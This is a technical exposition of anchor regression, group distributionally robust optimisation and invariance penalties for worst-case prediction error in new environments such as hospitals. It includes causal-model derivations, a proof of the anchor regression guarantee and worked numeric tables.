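# Anchor Regression, Group Distributionally Robust Optimisation and Invariance Penalties: Worst-Case Error in New Environments

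## Environments, distribution shift and worst-case error

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a predictor on several sources of data so that it also works on a source not used in training. The sources may be hospitals, laboratories, countries, camera sites or successive time periods. Researchers use three families of methods to limit how badly a predictor can fail on a new source: anchor regression, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), and penalties on differences between sources, such as invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and risk extrapolation (V-REx).

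Intensive care is a good example of the difficulty. In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks on patient records from four databases, one Dutch, one Swiss and two American. One task was to predict whether a patient would develop acute kidney injury in the next six hours. The score was the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A network trained on the Swiss database scored 0.826 on other Swiss patients. A network trained on the other three databases scored only 0.683 on Swiss patients, although those databases hold roughly eight times as many stays as the Swiss one.

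Models can do worse in new hospitals partly because local practices differ. If a hospital's sepsis protocol prescribes a fixed set of tests whenever doctors suspect infection, a model can learn to detect the tests instead of the disease, and it will do worse wherever the protocol differs. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) uses nine intensive care databases and lists further differences: measuring equipment and software, willingness to prescribe certain drugs, rules for which patients enter the database, and variables that some hospitals hardly record. The paper also gives an example of a relation that might stay the same, which is that vasopressors raise blood pressure. This is expected to hold everywhere. Vasopressor use is also associated with higher mortality, because clinicians give these drugs to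 severely ill patients, but that relation can change with treatment policy.

An *environment* (or domain) is a source of data with its own distribution, here a hospital or database. The *risk* of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there, $R_e(f)=\mathbb{E}_e[\ell(Y,f(X))]$, where $X$ denotes the covariates and $Y$ the outcome. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), the ordinary way to train a model, pools the data and minimises the average loss. With squared loss and a linear model, ERM is ordinary least squares (OLS). ERM is sound as long as future patients come from the same population as past ones.

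### One objective and many uncertainty sets

When they may not, one can ask for the predictor whose risk is lowest under the least favourable distribution that might turn up:

$$\min_f\ \sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(Y,f(X))].$$

The set $\mathcal{P}$ is the *uncertainty set*, also called the ambiguity set or the robustness set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces problems of this form to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

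The methods differ mainly in their choice of $\mathcal{P}$. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019) describes the two extremes for linear models with squared loss. The solution is OLS if $\mathcal{P}$ contains only the training distribution, and the vector of causal coefficients if $\mathcal{P}$ contains every distribution that could arise from interventions on the covariates, however strong. Anchor regression uses a set between these extremes, allowing shifts up to a user-chosen size in the directions along which the training environments already differ.

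In group DRO, the uncertainty set contains all mixtures of the training groups. The risk under a mixture is a weighted average of the group risks, so the supremum over all mixtures is the highest group risk. IRM and V-REx fit the scheme less neatly because they add a penalty for differences between training environments, and the user does not specify an uncertainty set.

### Three worst cases

Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, separates the observed environments $\mathcal{E}$ from a much larger collection $\mathcal{F}\supset\mathcal{E}$ in which the predictor should work. For instance, the data might come from ten countries, while $\mathcal{F}$ contains every country. This notation helps distinguish three numbers that are all called "worst case".

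We can estimate the worst risk over the training groups, $\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}}R_e(f)$, using fresh samples from the training environments. It is an upper bound on the risk in a new hospital if that hospital's data distribution is a mixture of the training hospitals' distributions, but otherwise it gives no guarantee.

The worst risk over a modelled set of shifts is the supremum in the objective above, with $\mathcal{P}$ derived from assumptions about how distributions shift. This value comes from a theorem and is an upper bound on the risk in any new environment whose distribution belongs to $\mathcal{P}$, but the bound is not guaranteed to hold for distributions outside $\mathcal{P}$.

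The worst risk in held-out environments, which the experimenter excludes from training and uses only for testing, can be measured without a causal model. But a maximum over a few members of $\mathcal{F}$ cannot exceed the supremum over all of $\mathcal{F}$, so, sampling error aside, it gives only a lower bound on the worst case. In the kidney-injury results, ordinary training gave AUROCs of 0.856, 0.835, 0.804 and 0.683 when each database was held out in turn. Without the result for the Swiss database, the lowest AUROC would be 0.804, and a fifth database could give a lower one than all four. Each figure also comes from a different network, since the training data changed every time, so no single predictor was tested on all four databases as new environments.

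### Kinds of shift

The table lists three kinds of shift from each of the two classifications in use. Covariate shift, a changed relation and changed group proportions describe changes in the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$; the formulas follow *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021). The other three describe changes in the process that produces the data.

| Shift | What changes | Illustration |
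|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p(x)$ becomes $q(x)$; $p(y\mid x)$ stays | A unit admits older patients, with the same risk at each age |
| Change in the relation between covariates and outcome (concept shift, or $Y\mid X$-shift) | $p(y\mid x)$ becomes $q(y\mid x)$ | A hospital starts to test everyone, so a test order no longer signals illness |
| Change in group proportions (sub-population shift) | The weights in $\sum_i\alpha_i\,p_i(x,y)$ | Surgical patients make up 72% of admissions in the Dutch database and 19% in one of the American ones |
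| Mean shift | The average of a variable; its spread stays | A monitor reads five units too high |
| Variance shift | The spread of a variable | One laboratory's measurements are noisier |
| Shift in a hidden confounder | The distribution of an unobserved cause of both $X$ and $Y$ | Patients arrive sicker in a way that no record captures |

A shift in the mean of one covariate may be a pure covariate shift, or it may also alter the relation between $X$ and $Y$, depending on the causal structure.

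Covariate shift is usually the milder problem because the relation to be learned stays the same. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), research has concentrated on it because it dominates in vision and language. The paper adds that when the relation changes in tabular data, the training source may offer little insight into the target. The kinds of shift are hard to tell apart. *Covariate*, *concept* and *label* shift (a change in how common each outcome is) are defined by true distributions, which *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) notes cannot be measured from a finite sample. The metrics it proposes are approximations and cannot establish that a particular kind of shift caused a loss of accuracy.

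### A small causal model

A *structural causal model* (SCM) is a list of equations, one per variable, each stating how that variable arises from its direct causes and some noise. Rothenhäusler and colleagues use this one:

```
A ───> X ───> Y
       ^      ^
       └─ H ──┘
```

$$H=\varepsilon_H,\qquad X=A+H+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y.$$

The three noise terms are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and $A$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. For example, $A$ could stand for two hospitals with different dosing habits, $X$ for the dose of a drug, $Y$ for a blood value that the drug raises, and $H$ for the severity of the illness, which nobody recorded. $H$ is a *hidden confounder* because it is unrecorded and influences both the covariate and the outcome. One extra unit of $X$ raises $Y$ by 1, but least squares gives a coefficient of $5/3$ because patients on higher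 doses tend to be more severely ill, and severity also raises $Y$ directly.

The variable $A$ changes $X$, is independent of the confounder $H$, and affects $Y$ only through $X$. A variable with these properties is called an *instrument*, and it can be used to estimate the causal effect of $X$ on $Y$ despite the confounder. Any variation in $Y$ with $A$ must come through $X$, so the ratio $\mathrm{Cov}(A,Y)/\mathrm{Cov}(A,X)$ recovers the causal coefficient, here $1/1=1$. Two-stage least squares extends this idea to several covariates. The conditions are hard to meet. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023) note in *Causality-oriented robustness* that when the instrument is an environment label, the environments must differ only through interventions on the covariates, and there must be more environments than covariates. The first of these conditions fails, for example, when one hospital treats sicker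 patients than the others.

In this model, new environments arise from *shift interventions*. A shift intervention adds a value to one variable, which also changes the variables downstream of it in the graph. Setting $A$ to a fixed number $v$ gives $X=v+H+\varepsilon_X$. The two training hospitals have $v=1$ and $v=-1$, and an unseen one might have $v=5$. The average of $Y$ also shifts by $v$, although the equation for $Y$ stays the same.

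Something less obvious happens to the relation between the two. In the shifted environment the best guess of $H$ given $X=x$ is $(x-v)/2$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x]=x+2\cdot\frac{x-v}{2}=2x-v.$$

The regression line has slope 2 in every hospital, but its intercept depends on $v$, so a simple mean shift in the covariate has changed $p(y\mid x)$. In *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) observe more generally that, in linear models with hidden confounding, additive shifts in the covariates can alter both $p(x)$ and $p(y\mid x)$. Methods built for covariate shift alone therefore do not cover these shifts.

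### Causal predictors: constant risk and its price

Suppose first that there is no hidden confounder. Let $Y=f(X_{\mathrm{pa}})+\varepsilon_Y$, where $X_{\mathrm{pa}}$ are the direct causes of $Y$ and the noise is independent of them. Bühlmann requires that an environment neither act on $Y$ directly nor change the mechanism from $X$ to $Y$. The distribution of the covariates may change arbitrarily. Then $Y$ given $X_{\mathrm{pa}}$ has the same distribution in every environment, since it depends only on $f$ and the noise. The error of the predictor $f(X_{\mathrm{pa}})$ is always $\varepsilon_Y$, so its risk is constant. Bühlmann credits this observation to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) reversed the argument and used invariance across experimental settings to search for the causes.

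For risk to be constant across environments, the noise in $Y$ must have the same variance in each one, in addition to $Y$ having the same relation to its causes. If measurements of $Y$ are noisier in one hospital, the squared error can differ between hospitals even when the conditional mean of $Y$ given its causes is the same everywhere. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls the assumption of equal noise variance domain homoskedasticity. Any method that infers causes from equal risks needs this assumption, but a method that compares conditional means does not.

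With the hidden confounder back in place, the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ does shift, as the moving intercept showed. Yet the causal predictor, which multiplies $X$ by 1, keeps its constant risk. Its error is $Y-X=2H+\varepsilon_Y$, and no intervention on $X$ can reach either term. For a general coefficient $b$ the risk in the environment with shift $v$ works out as

$$R_v(b)=(1-b)^2(v^2+1)+(3-b)^2+1.$$

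At $b=1$ this equals 5 for every $v$. For any other $b$ it grows without limit as $v$ grows, so the causal coefficient solves the min-sup problem when the uncertainty set contains shifts in $X$ of every size.

The causal predictor has higher risk than OLS when shifts are small. The OLS coefficient $5/3$ has risk 3.22 at $v=0$ and 3.67 in the two training hospitals, compared with 5 for the causal predictor. The two risks are equal at $v=2$, twice the shift seen in training, and at $v=5$ the OLS risk is 14.3. OLS does better near the training data because it uses the link between dose and severity, which the causal predictor ignores. Someone who expects moderate shifts and chooses the causal predictor therefore accepts higher risk in exchange for protection that may never be needed.

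The causal predictor is also not protected against shifts in the confounder $H$. If $v$ stays at 0 and $H$ shifts by $t$, the causal predictor's risk becomes $5+4t^2$, while that of OLS is about $3.22+1.78t^2$, which is lower at every $t$. Rothenhäusler and colleagues found the same ordering in a related example with shifts in $H$. A claim that a causal predictor is robust therefore needs to specify which variable shifts.

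### Balls around the training distribution

A large literature on distributionally robust optimisation does not use causal models. It takes $\mathcal{P}=\{P: D(P,P_0)\le\rho\}$, the set of all distributions within distance $\rho$ of a reference $P_0$, usually the training data. The discrepancy $D$ may be a $\phi$-divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes, or a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) notes that a ball in Kullback–Leibler divergence, one of the $\phi$-divergences, excludes any distribution that puts mass where the reference has none. The distribution from a hospital with dose levels absent from training would therefore lie outside such a ball at any radius.

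Kuhn and colleagues explain that the user can shrink the radius $\rho$ as data accumulate, until the problem becomes ordinary risk minimisation under the true distribution. This suits uncertainty from a limited sample, but not uncertainty about a new hospital, because more patients from the old hospitals do not bring the new one's distribution any closer. Shen and colleagues also object to the set's shape, because a ball covers nearby distributions in every direction, whereas real environments often differ in only a few. Reaching one distant environment requires a large radius, so the predictor must also guard against many distributions that nobody expects. This reduces accuracy, and the loss grows with the number of covariates. Shen and colleagues argue for an uncertainty set that extends further in some directions than in others, with those directions chosen from the differences between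 training environments.

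## Anchor regression and its guarantee

Anchor regression takes the directions of its uncertainty set from the data. The user supplies an *anchor* $A$, a variable that records where each training observation came from. The covariates, the outcome and the hidden variables must not influence $A$. It is usually the environment label, but it can also be a date or another numerical quantity. The method penalises how much the average prediction error varies with $A$. The trained predictor needs only the covariates, not $A$, so a hospital that was not in the training data can use it.

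### The estimator

Centre all variables at zero and write $r_b=Y-X^\top b$ for the residual of the linear predictor with coefficients $b$. Let $P_A r_b$ be the best linear prediction of that residual from $A$. Rothenhäusler and colleagues define the population estimator as

$$b^\gamma=\arg\min_b\ \mathbb{E}\big[(r_b-P_A r_b)^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_A r_b)^2\big],$$

with expectations over the training distribution. The first term is the part of the squared error that $A$ does not account for, and the second is the part that it does. The two parts add up to the ordinary mean squared error, so the objective also equals $\mathbb{E}[r_b^2]+(\gamma-1)\,\mathbb{E}[(P_A r_b)^2]$. For $\gamma>1$ this is least squares plus a penalty.

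With $n$ observations, stack the covariates, outcomes and anchors into $\mathbf X$, $\mathbf Y$ and $\mathbf A$, and let $\Pi=\mathbf A(\mathbf A^\top\mathbf A)^{-1}\mathbf A^\top$ be the matrix that projects onto the columns of $\mathbf A$. The sample estimator is

$$\hat b^\gamma=\arg\min_b\ \|(I-\Pi)(\mathbf Y-\mathbf Xb)\|^2+\gamma\,\|\Pi(\mathbf Y-\mathbf Xb)\|^2.$$

When the anchor is an environment label, the projection replaces every residual by the mean residual of its environment. For their hospital data, Londschien and colleagues therefore write the objective as a sum over environments,

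$$\sum_{e}\Big[\sum_{i\in e} r_i^2+(\gamma-1)\,n_e\,\bar r_e^{\,2}\Big],$$

where $n_e$ is the number of observations in environment $e$ and $\bar r_e$ is their mean residual. A model that predicts too high in one hospital and too low in another pays the penalty. A model whose errors average to zero in each hospital pays nothing, even if its errors are far more widely spread in one hospital than in the next.

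The penalty weights each environment by $n_e$, so a hospital with eight times as many observations as another has eight times the weight. Rothenhäusler and colleagues usually advise weighting environments equally when their sizes differ a lot, because otherwise a few can dominate. Reweighting also changes the set of shifts the predictor protects against.

Ordinary regression software can do the computation. Define

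$$\tilde{\mathbf X}=(I-\Pi)\mathbf X+\sqrt\gamma\,\Pi\mathbf X,\qquad \tilde{\mathbf Y}=(I-\Pi)\mathbf Y+\sqrt\gamma\,\Pi\mathbf Y,$$

and regress $\tilde{\mathbf Y}$ on $\tilde{\mathbf X}$ by least squares. The two parts of each transformed residual are orthogonal, so its squared length is exactly the objective above. For hospitals, the transformation keeps each patient's deviation from the hospital mean and multiplies the hospital mean's distance from the overall mean by $\sqrt\gamma$. At $\gamma=4$ the hospitals end up twice as far apart as they were. Rothenhäusler and colleagues interpret the result as artificial data from stronger interventions, to which one then fits OLS. With more covariates than observations, a lasso or elastic-net penalty goes on top in the usual way. The p-values that the software prints are not valid, however, because hidden confounding can bias the fit.

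### What γ interpolates between

With a single covariate, the effect of $\gamma$ is easy to see. Split the variance of $X$ into a part within environments, $\sigma_w^2$, and a part between environment means, $\sigma_b^2$. Let $\beta_w$ be the regression slope within environments and $\beta_b$ the slope through the environment means. Minimising the objective gives

$$b^\gamma=\frac{\sigma_w^2\,\beta_w+\gamma\,\sigma_b^2\,\beta_b}{\sigma_w^2+\gamma\,\sigma_b^2}.$$

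At $\gamma=0$ the estimate is the within-environment slope. Statisticians call this *partialling out* the anchor, or adjusting for it, which means regressing $X$ and $Y$ on $A$ and then regressing the residuals of $Y$ on those of $X$. At $\gamma=1$ the two sources of variation keep their natural weights, and the estimate is OLS on the pooled data. As $\gamma\to\infty$ the estimate approaches the slope between the environment means. This limit is two-stage least squares, which first predicts $X$ from $A$ (here the prediction is the environment mean) and then regresses $Y$ on that prediction.

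Two-stage least squares has no unique solution when there are few environments and many covariates. For example, two hospitals impose only one linear condition on the coefficients, which is that the difference in mean outcome equals the difference in mean prediction. With a hundred covariates, infinitely many coefficient vectors satisfy it. The last limit of anchor regression still exists in this case, provided OLS is well defined. It is the coefficient vector with the smallest mean squared error among those that set every environment's mean residual to zero.

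Econometricians had the same formula decades earlier, in work that Rothenhäusler and colleagues trace to Theil (1958) and Nagar (1959). They credit Martin Emil Jakobsen with noticing the connection. A *k-class estimator* with parameter $\kappa\le1$ minimises $r^\top\big(I-\kappa(I-\Pi)\big)r$, where $r$ is the vector of residuals. The anchor objective rearranges to

$$r^\top(I-\Pi)r+\gamma\,r^\top\Pi r=\gamma\,r^\top\Big(I-\big(1-\tfrac1\gamma\big)(I-\Pi)\Big)r,$$

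so the two coincide with $\kappa=1-1/\gamma$. OLS has $\kappa=0$, two-stage least squares has $\kappa=1$, and $\gamma=5$ corresponds to $\kappa=0.8$. The purposes differ. Econometricians use values of $\kappa$ other than 1 to estimate causal coefficients, often with better statistical properties than two-stage least squares. In anchor regression an intermediate value is a target in its own right, because it solves a worst-case problem.

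### Theorem 1

Some familiar penalties can be derived from a worst case, and ridge regression is an example. If each covariate $X_k$ in the test data carries an additional measurement error $\xi_k$, with mean zero and independent of everything else, the expected squared error grows by $\sum_k\mathbb{E}[\xi_k^2]\,b_k^2$. If each error variance can be as large as some constant, the worst-case error is the training loss plus that constant times $\sum_k b_k^2$, which is the ridge regression objective. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove a similar identity for the anchor penalty (Theorem 1), with shifts that propagate through a causal system in place of independent measurement errors.

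Collect the covariates, outcome and hidden variables in one vector $Z=(X,Y,H)$. The training data follow the linear structural causal model

$$Z=\mathbf B Z+\varepsilon+\mathbf M A.$$

The matrix $\mathbf B$ contains the effects of these variables on one another, and $\mathbf M$ contains the direct effects of the anchor on each of them. Both are unknown constants. In a new environment, a shift $v$ replaces $\mathbf MA$, so that $Z=\mathbf BZ+\varepsilon+v$, while $\mathbf B$ and the distribution of $\varepsilon$ stay the same.

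The theorem assumes that the anchor is independent of the noise $\varepsilon$, that the components of $\varepsilon$ are independent of one another with mean zero and finite variance, and that the matrix $I-\mathbf B$ is invertible, so that the equations have exactly one solution. No variable has to be Gaussian, and the graph may contain feedback loops. The anchor may also act directly on the outcome or on the hidden variables, so it need not be an instrument. Rothenhäusler and colleagues stress in their revised abstract that the guarantees still hold in that case.

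The uncertainty set is

$$C^\gamma=\big\{v=\mathbf M\delta:\ \delta\text{ uncorrelated with }\varepsilon,\ \ \mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top]\preceq\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\big\},$$

where $\delta$ may be random or constant. The sign $\preceq$ means that in every direction the mean square of $\delta$ is at most $\gamma$ times that of the training anchor. The theorem states that, for every $b$,

$$\sup_{v\in C^\gamma}\mathbb{E}_v\big[(Y-X^\top b)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(r_b-P_Ar_b)^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_Ar_b)^2\big].$$

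The proof is short. Start by solving the model for $Z$, which gives $Z=(I-\mathbf B)^{-1}(\varepsilon+v)$. The residual $Y-X^\top b$ is a linear combination of entries of $Z$, so some vector $w_b$, which depends on $b$ and $\mathbf B$ but not on the shift, satisfies

$$Y-X^\top b=w_b^\top\varepsilon+w_b^\top v.$$

Now square this and take expectations. The noise has mean zero and is uncorrelated with the shift, so the cross term vanishes:

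$$\mathbb{E}_v\big[(Y-X^\top b)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(w_b^\top\varepsilon)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(w_b^\top v)^2\big].$$

Only the last term depends on the environment. For $v=\mathbf M\delta$ in $C^\gamma$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w_b^\top v)^2\big]=w_b^\top\mathbf M\,\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top]\,\mathbf M^\top w_b\ \le\ \gamma\,w_b^\top\mathbf M\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\,\mathbf M^\top w_b=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(w_b^\top\mathbf MA)^2\big].$$

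Equality holds, for example, when $\delta$ is $\sqrt\gamma$ times an independent copy of $A$, so the right-hand side is the supremum.

We now express both terms through the training data, where the shift is $\mathbf MA$ and the residual is $r_b=w_b^\top\varepsilon+w_b^\top\mathbf MA$. The first part of the residual is independent of $A$ and the second is linear in $A$, so $P_Ar_b=w_b^\top\mathbf MA$ and $r_b-P_Ar_b=w_b^\top\varepsilon$. Substituting these completes the proof.

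The identity holds for every $b$, so the anchor objective equals the worst-case risk over $C^\gamma$ of any linear predictor, including OLS. Computing it does not require estimating $\mathbf B$ or $\mathbf M$, or knowing the number of hidden variables.

### How large a shift γ covers

*Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) describes $\gamma$ as the factor that multiplies the heterogeneity observed in the data. This factor applies to the squared size of shifts, so $\gamma=5$ covers shifts $\sqrt5\approx2.24$ times as large as those in training.

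At $\gamma=1$ the worst-case risk over the modelled set equals the average training risk, which can be well below the risk in the least favourable training hospital. For $K$ equally large environments whose mean shifts span $K-1$ dimensions, the maximum for centred means, a direct calculation shows that the shift of an individual training environment belongs to $C^\gamma$ only if $\gamma\ge K-1$. With two hospitals $\gamma=1$ is enough, but with ten, $\gamma$ must be at least 9. For example, if one hospital has a mean shift of 9 and the other nine have $-1$ each, the average squared shift is 9, but the outlying hospital's squared shift is 81, nine times that average.

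### The two-hospital model again

In the dosing model of the previous section, $A=\pm1$, $X=A+H+\varepsilon_X$ and $Y=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y$. The slope within each hospital was 2. The hospital means are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, so the slope between them is 1. Within hospitals $X$ has variance 2, and between them 1. The interpolation formula gives

$$b^\gamma=\frac{2\cdot2+\gamma\cdot1}{2+\gamma}=\frac{\gamma+4}{\gamma+2},$$

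or 2, 1.67, 1.29 and 1 for $\gamma=0$, 1, 5 and $\infty$.

Minimising the objective directly also gives this answer. With $v^2$ at its largest allowed value $\gamma$, the risk formula from the previous section becomes $(1-b)^2(\gamma+1)+(3-b)^2+1$. Setting its derivative to zero gives $(3-b)+(1+\gamma)(1-b)=0$, whose solution is the formula above.

The table lists the mean squared error of the four predictors at several fixed shifts.

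| Predictor | $b$ | $v=0$ | $v=1$ (training) | $v=1.8$ | $v=\sqrt5$ | $v=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partialling out, $\gamma=0$ | 2 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 6.24 | 8.00 | 28.00 |
| OLS, $\gamma=1$ | 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 4.66 | 5.44 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma=5$ | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.28 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
| Causal coefficient, $\gamma\to\infty$ | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

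Each of the first three predictors has the lowest error where the theorem implies it should: at $v=0$ for $\gamma=0$, in the training hospitals for $\gamma=1$, and at $v=\sqrt5$ for $\gamma=5$. Compared with OLS, the predictor with $\gamma=5$ has about 12% higher error in the training hospitals and about 19% lower error at the edge of the set. The two have equal error at a shift of roughly 1.48.

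The worst-case risk of $b^\gamma$ over its own set is $5-4/(\gamma+2)$. At $\gamma=5$ this is 4.43, compared with 5 for the causal coefficient, and the difference shrinks as $\gamma$ grows. Outside the set the risk continues to rise, but in this model it stays below 5 until $v^2=2\gamma+2$. For $\gamma=5$ this is a shift of about 3.46, well beyond the 2.24 that the theorem covers. Anchor regression therefore still has lower risk than the causal coefficient if the shift is slightly underestimated. At $v=5$ the causal coefficient has lower risk than anchor regression, and OLS has much higher risk than both.

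### An anchor that acts on the hidden variable

In the dosing model the anchor happens to be a valid instrument, so the limit $\gamma\to\infty$ recovers the causal coefficient. In another example, Rothenhäusler and colleagues let the anchor act on the confounder:

$$H=A+\varepsilon_H,\qquad X=H+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y.$$

Doctors at every hospital now follow the same dosing rule, but one hospital receives sicker patients. An extra unit of dose still raises the blood value by 1. A new environment replaces $A$ with a number $t$, which makes its patients more or less severely ill than the training average.

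The residual is $(3-b)H+(1-b)\varepsilon_X+\varepsilon_Y$, so the risk is $(3-b)^2(t^2+1)+(1-b)^2+1$. Minimising as before gives $b^\gamma=(3\gamma+4)/(\gamma+2)$. The coefficient now moves away from the causal effect as $\gamma$ grows.

| Predictor | $b$ | Risk when severity shifts by $t$ | At $t=1.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal coefficient | 1 | $5+4t^2$ | 17.96 |
| Partialling out, $\gamma=0$ | 2 | $3+t^2$ | 6.24 |
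| OLS, $\gamma=1$ | 2.33 | $3.22+0.44t^2$ | 4.66 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma=5$ | 2.71 | $4.02+0.08t^2$ | 4.28 |
| Limit $\gamma\to\infty$ | 3 | $5$ | 5.00 |

The causal coefficient has a higher risk than partialling out, OLS and anchor regression with $\gamma=5$ at every $t$, including zero. One more unit of severity raises the average dose by 1 and the average blood value by 3, of which 1 comes through the dose and 2 directly. A predictor with slope 3 follows this change exactly, whereas the causal slope of 1 misses two thirds of it. Robust prediction and causal estimation are separate goals in this model. The slope of 3 would be useless to a doctor deciding on a dose, because raising the dose does not make the patient sicker.

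Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate this structure with bicycle rentals. The two training periods differ in humidity, an unrecorded variable that influences both temperature and rentals, and the forecaster wants protection against further changes in humidity. In another example, they predict a city's economic output from pollution. The periods differ in output itself, which then affects pollution, so protection against shifts in pollution alone would make little sense. The estimator is the same in all these cases, and its user need not know which variable the anchor affects, but must assume that future environments will differ from the average one in the same way as the training environments did.

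### Quantiles in place of a worst case

The anchor objective also has an interpretation that needs no causal model. Suppose that $(X,Y,A)$ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. Given the anchor, the expected squared error is a term constant in $A$ plus the square of $P_Ar_b$. Since $P_Ar_b$ is Gaussian with mean zero, its square follows a scaled $\chi^2_1$ distribution. The $\alpha$-quantile of $\mathbb{E}[r_b^2\mid A]$ therefore equals the anchor objective with $\gamma$ set to the $\alpha$-quantile of $\chi^2_1$. Minimising the 95% quantile requires $\gamma=3.84$, and $\gamma=5$ corresponds to about 97.5%. OLS, with $\gamma=1$, minimises the 68% quantile.

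Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove a version for discrete environments that differ only in their means, where the means of the training environments and the new one are independent draws from a single normal distribution. The new environment's risk then stays below the objective with probability $\alpha$. This is easier to relate to a hospital than a supremum is, but the assumption is strong, and a handful of hospitals gives only a rough idea of how their means vary. When data are not Gaussian, Rothenhäusler and colleagues do not recommend setting $\gamma$ from the $\chi^2$ table, and they use cross-validation over held-out levels of the anchor.

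### Anchor stability

If the solutions at $\gamma=0$ and $\gamma\to\infty$ agree, every $\gamma$ in between gives the same solution, and Rothenhäusler and colleagues call the coefficient vector *anchor stable*. Under the assumptions of Theorem 1, and if some predictor has a mean residual that does not vary with the anchor, an anchor-stable vector has the same risk for all shifts in the directions of $\mathbf M$, however large, and a regression on the shifted data would return the same coefficients.

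The paper also concludes that, under further assumptions, the stable coefficients are the total causal effects of the covariates and no hidden variable confounds them. The assumptions are that the graph has no cycles, an anchor acts on every covariate, and *faithfulness* holds, which rules out effects that cancel exactly.

A small change to the dosing model illustrates what faithfulness excludes. Suppose the hospital also affects the recorded blood value directly, $Y=X+2H+A+\varepsilon_Y$, perhaps because the two laboratories calibrate their instruments differently. The slope within hospitals is still 2, but the slope between them rises from 1 to 2, so $b^\gamma=2$ for every $\gamma$. The risk is 3 under any shift along the direction seen in training, consistent with the predictive result. However, the causal effect is 1, and severity still confounds it. If the noise is Gaussian, $A$, $X$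 and $Y$ have the same joint distribution as in a model with no confounder and an effect of 2, so no test on these data could detect the error. Exact cancellation is a coincidence, but in small samples approximate cancellation would look the same. Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend anchor stability mainly for screening large numbers of possible effects, where a false lead does little harm.

### Estimation from a finite sample

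With a fixed number of covariates, the sample estimator converges to $b^\gamma$ as data accumulate. For settings with more covariates than observations, Rothenhäusler and colleagues bound the excess of the estimated predictor's worst-case risk over the best attainable one. The result applies to discrete anchors with equal weights, Gaussian noise and a lasso penalty of suitable size, and it needs a standard condition on how strongly the covariates correlate. With high probability the excess is of order

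$$\frac{s\,(\log d+\log K)}{n_{\min}},$$

where $d$ is the number of covariates, $s$ the number of non-zero entries in $b^\gamma$, $K$ the number of environments and $n_{\min}$ the size of the smallest one. The ordinary lasso has a rate of $s\log d/n$. The price of robustness is thus small when environments are of similar size, but one very small hospital slows the whole estimate down. The bound treats the $K$ environments as given. More patients per hospital reduce the excess, but they do not make the set $C^\gamma$ any more representative of hospitals elsewhere.

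### Shifts outside the theorem

The theorem covers only shifts of the form $v=\mathbf M\delta$. If the training hospitals differ only in dosing habits, it covers only bounded changes in those habits. In one of the paper's examples, a single anchor moves a covariate by 1 and a hidden variable by 2, so the theorem covers only shifts that move the hidden variable exactly twice as far as the covariate. Adding anchors widens the set of covered shifts, but anchors for changes that never occur make the predictor needlessly conservative. Protecting against shifts in one direction can also increase the risk under shifts in another. In the original dosing model, the predictor with $\gamma=5$ does worse than OLS for shifts in severity of every size. A later section discusses this problem.

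The set is also centred on the average of the training environments, so it covers unnecessary shifts if one already knows which way the next environment will differ. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) extends the method to sets centred elsewhere. It also covers unobserved anchors that have one or two observable proxies. Using a noisy proxy as the anchor weakens the guarantee. In the dosing model, a proxy equal to $A$ plus independent noise of variance 1 recovers only half of the penalty term. Anchor regression with $\gamma=5$ on this proxy gives the same solution as $\gamma=3$ on $A$ itself, and the range of covered shifts falls from 2.24 to 1.73.

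Exogeneity can also fail in hospital data. If doctors refer their most severe cases to one centre, the severity of the illness influences the hospital label. The label is then no longer independent of the noise, so the step of the proof that separates $w_b^\top\varepsilon$ from $w_b^\top\mathbf MA$ is invalid.

The guarantee requires the coefficients in $\mathbf B$ to be the same in every hospital. Suppose the drug is twice as potent in a new hospital, so that $Y=2X+2H+\varepsilon_Y$, and that dosing habits there are exactly average ($v=0$). The predictor with $\gamma=5$ then has a risk of 8.88, twice the guaranteed worst case of 4.43. The noise must also stay the same. A hospital with a more varied mix of patients, or with less precise measurements, changes $\mathbb{E}[(w_b^\top\varepsilon)^2]$, which the proof treats as constant. Differences in variance between the training hospitals contain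 information about such changes, but the anchor penalty uses only differences in means. A later method, DRIG, uses both.

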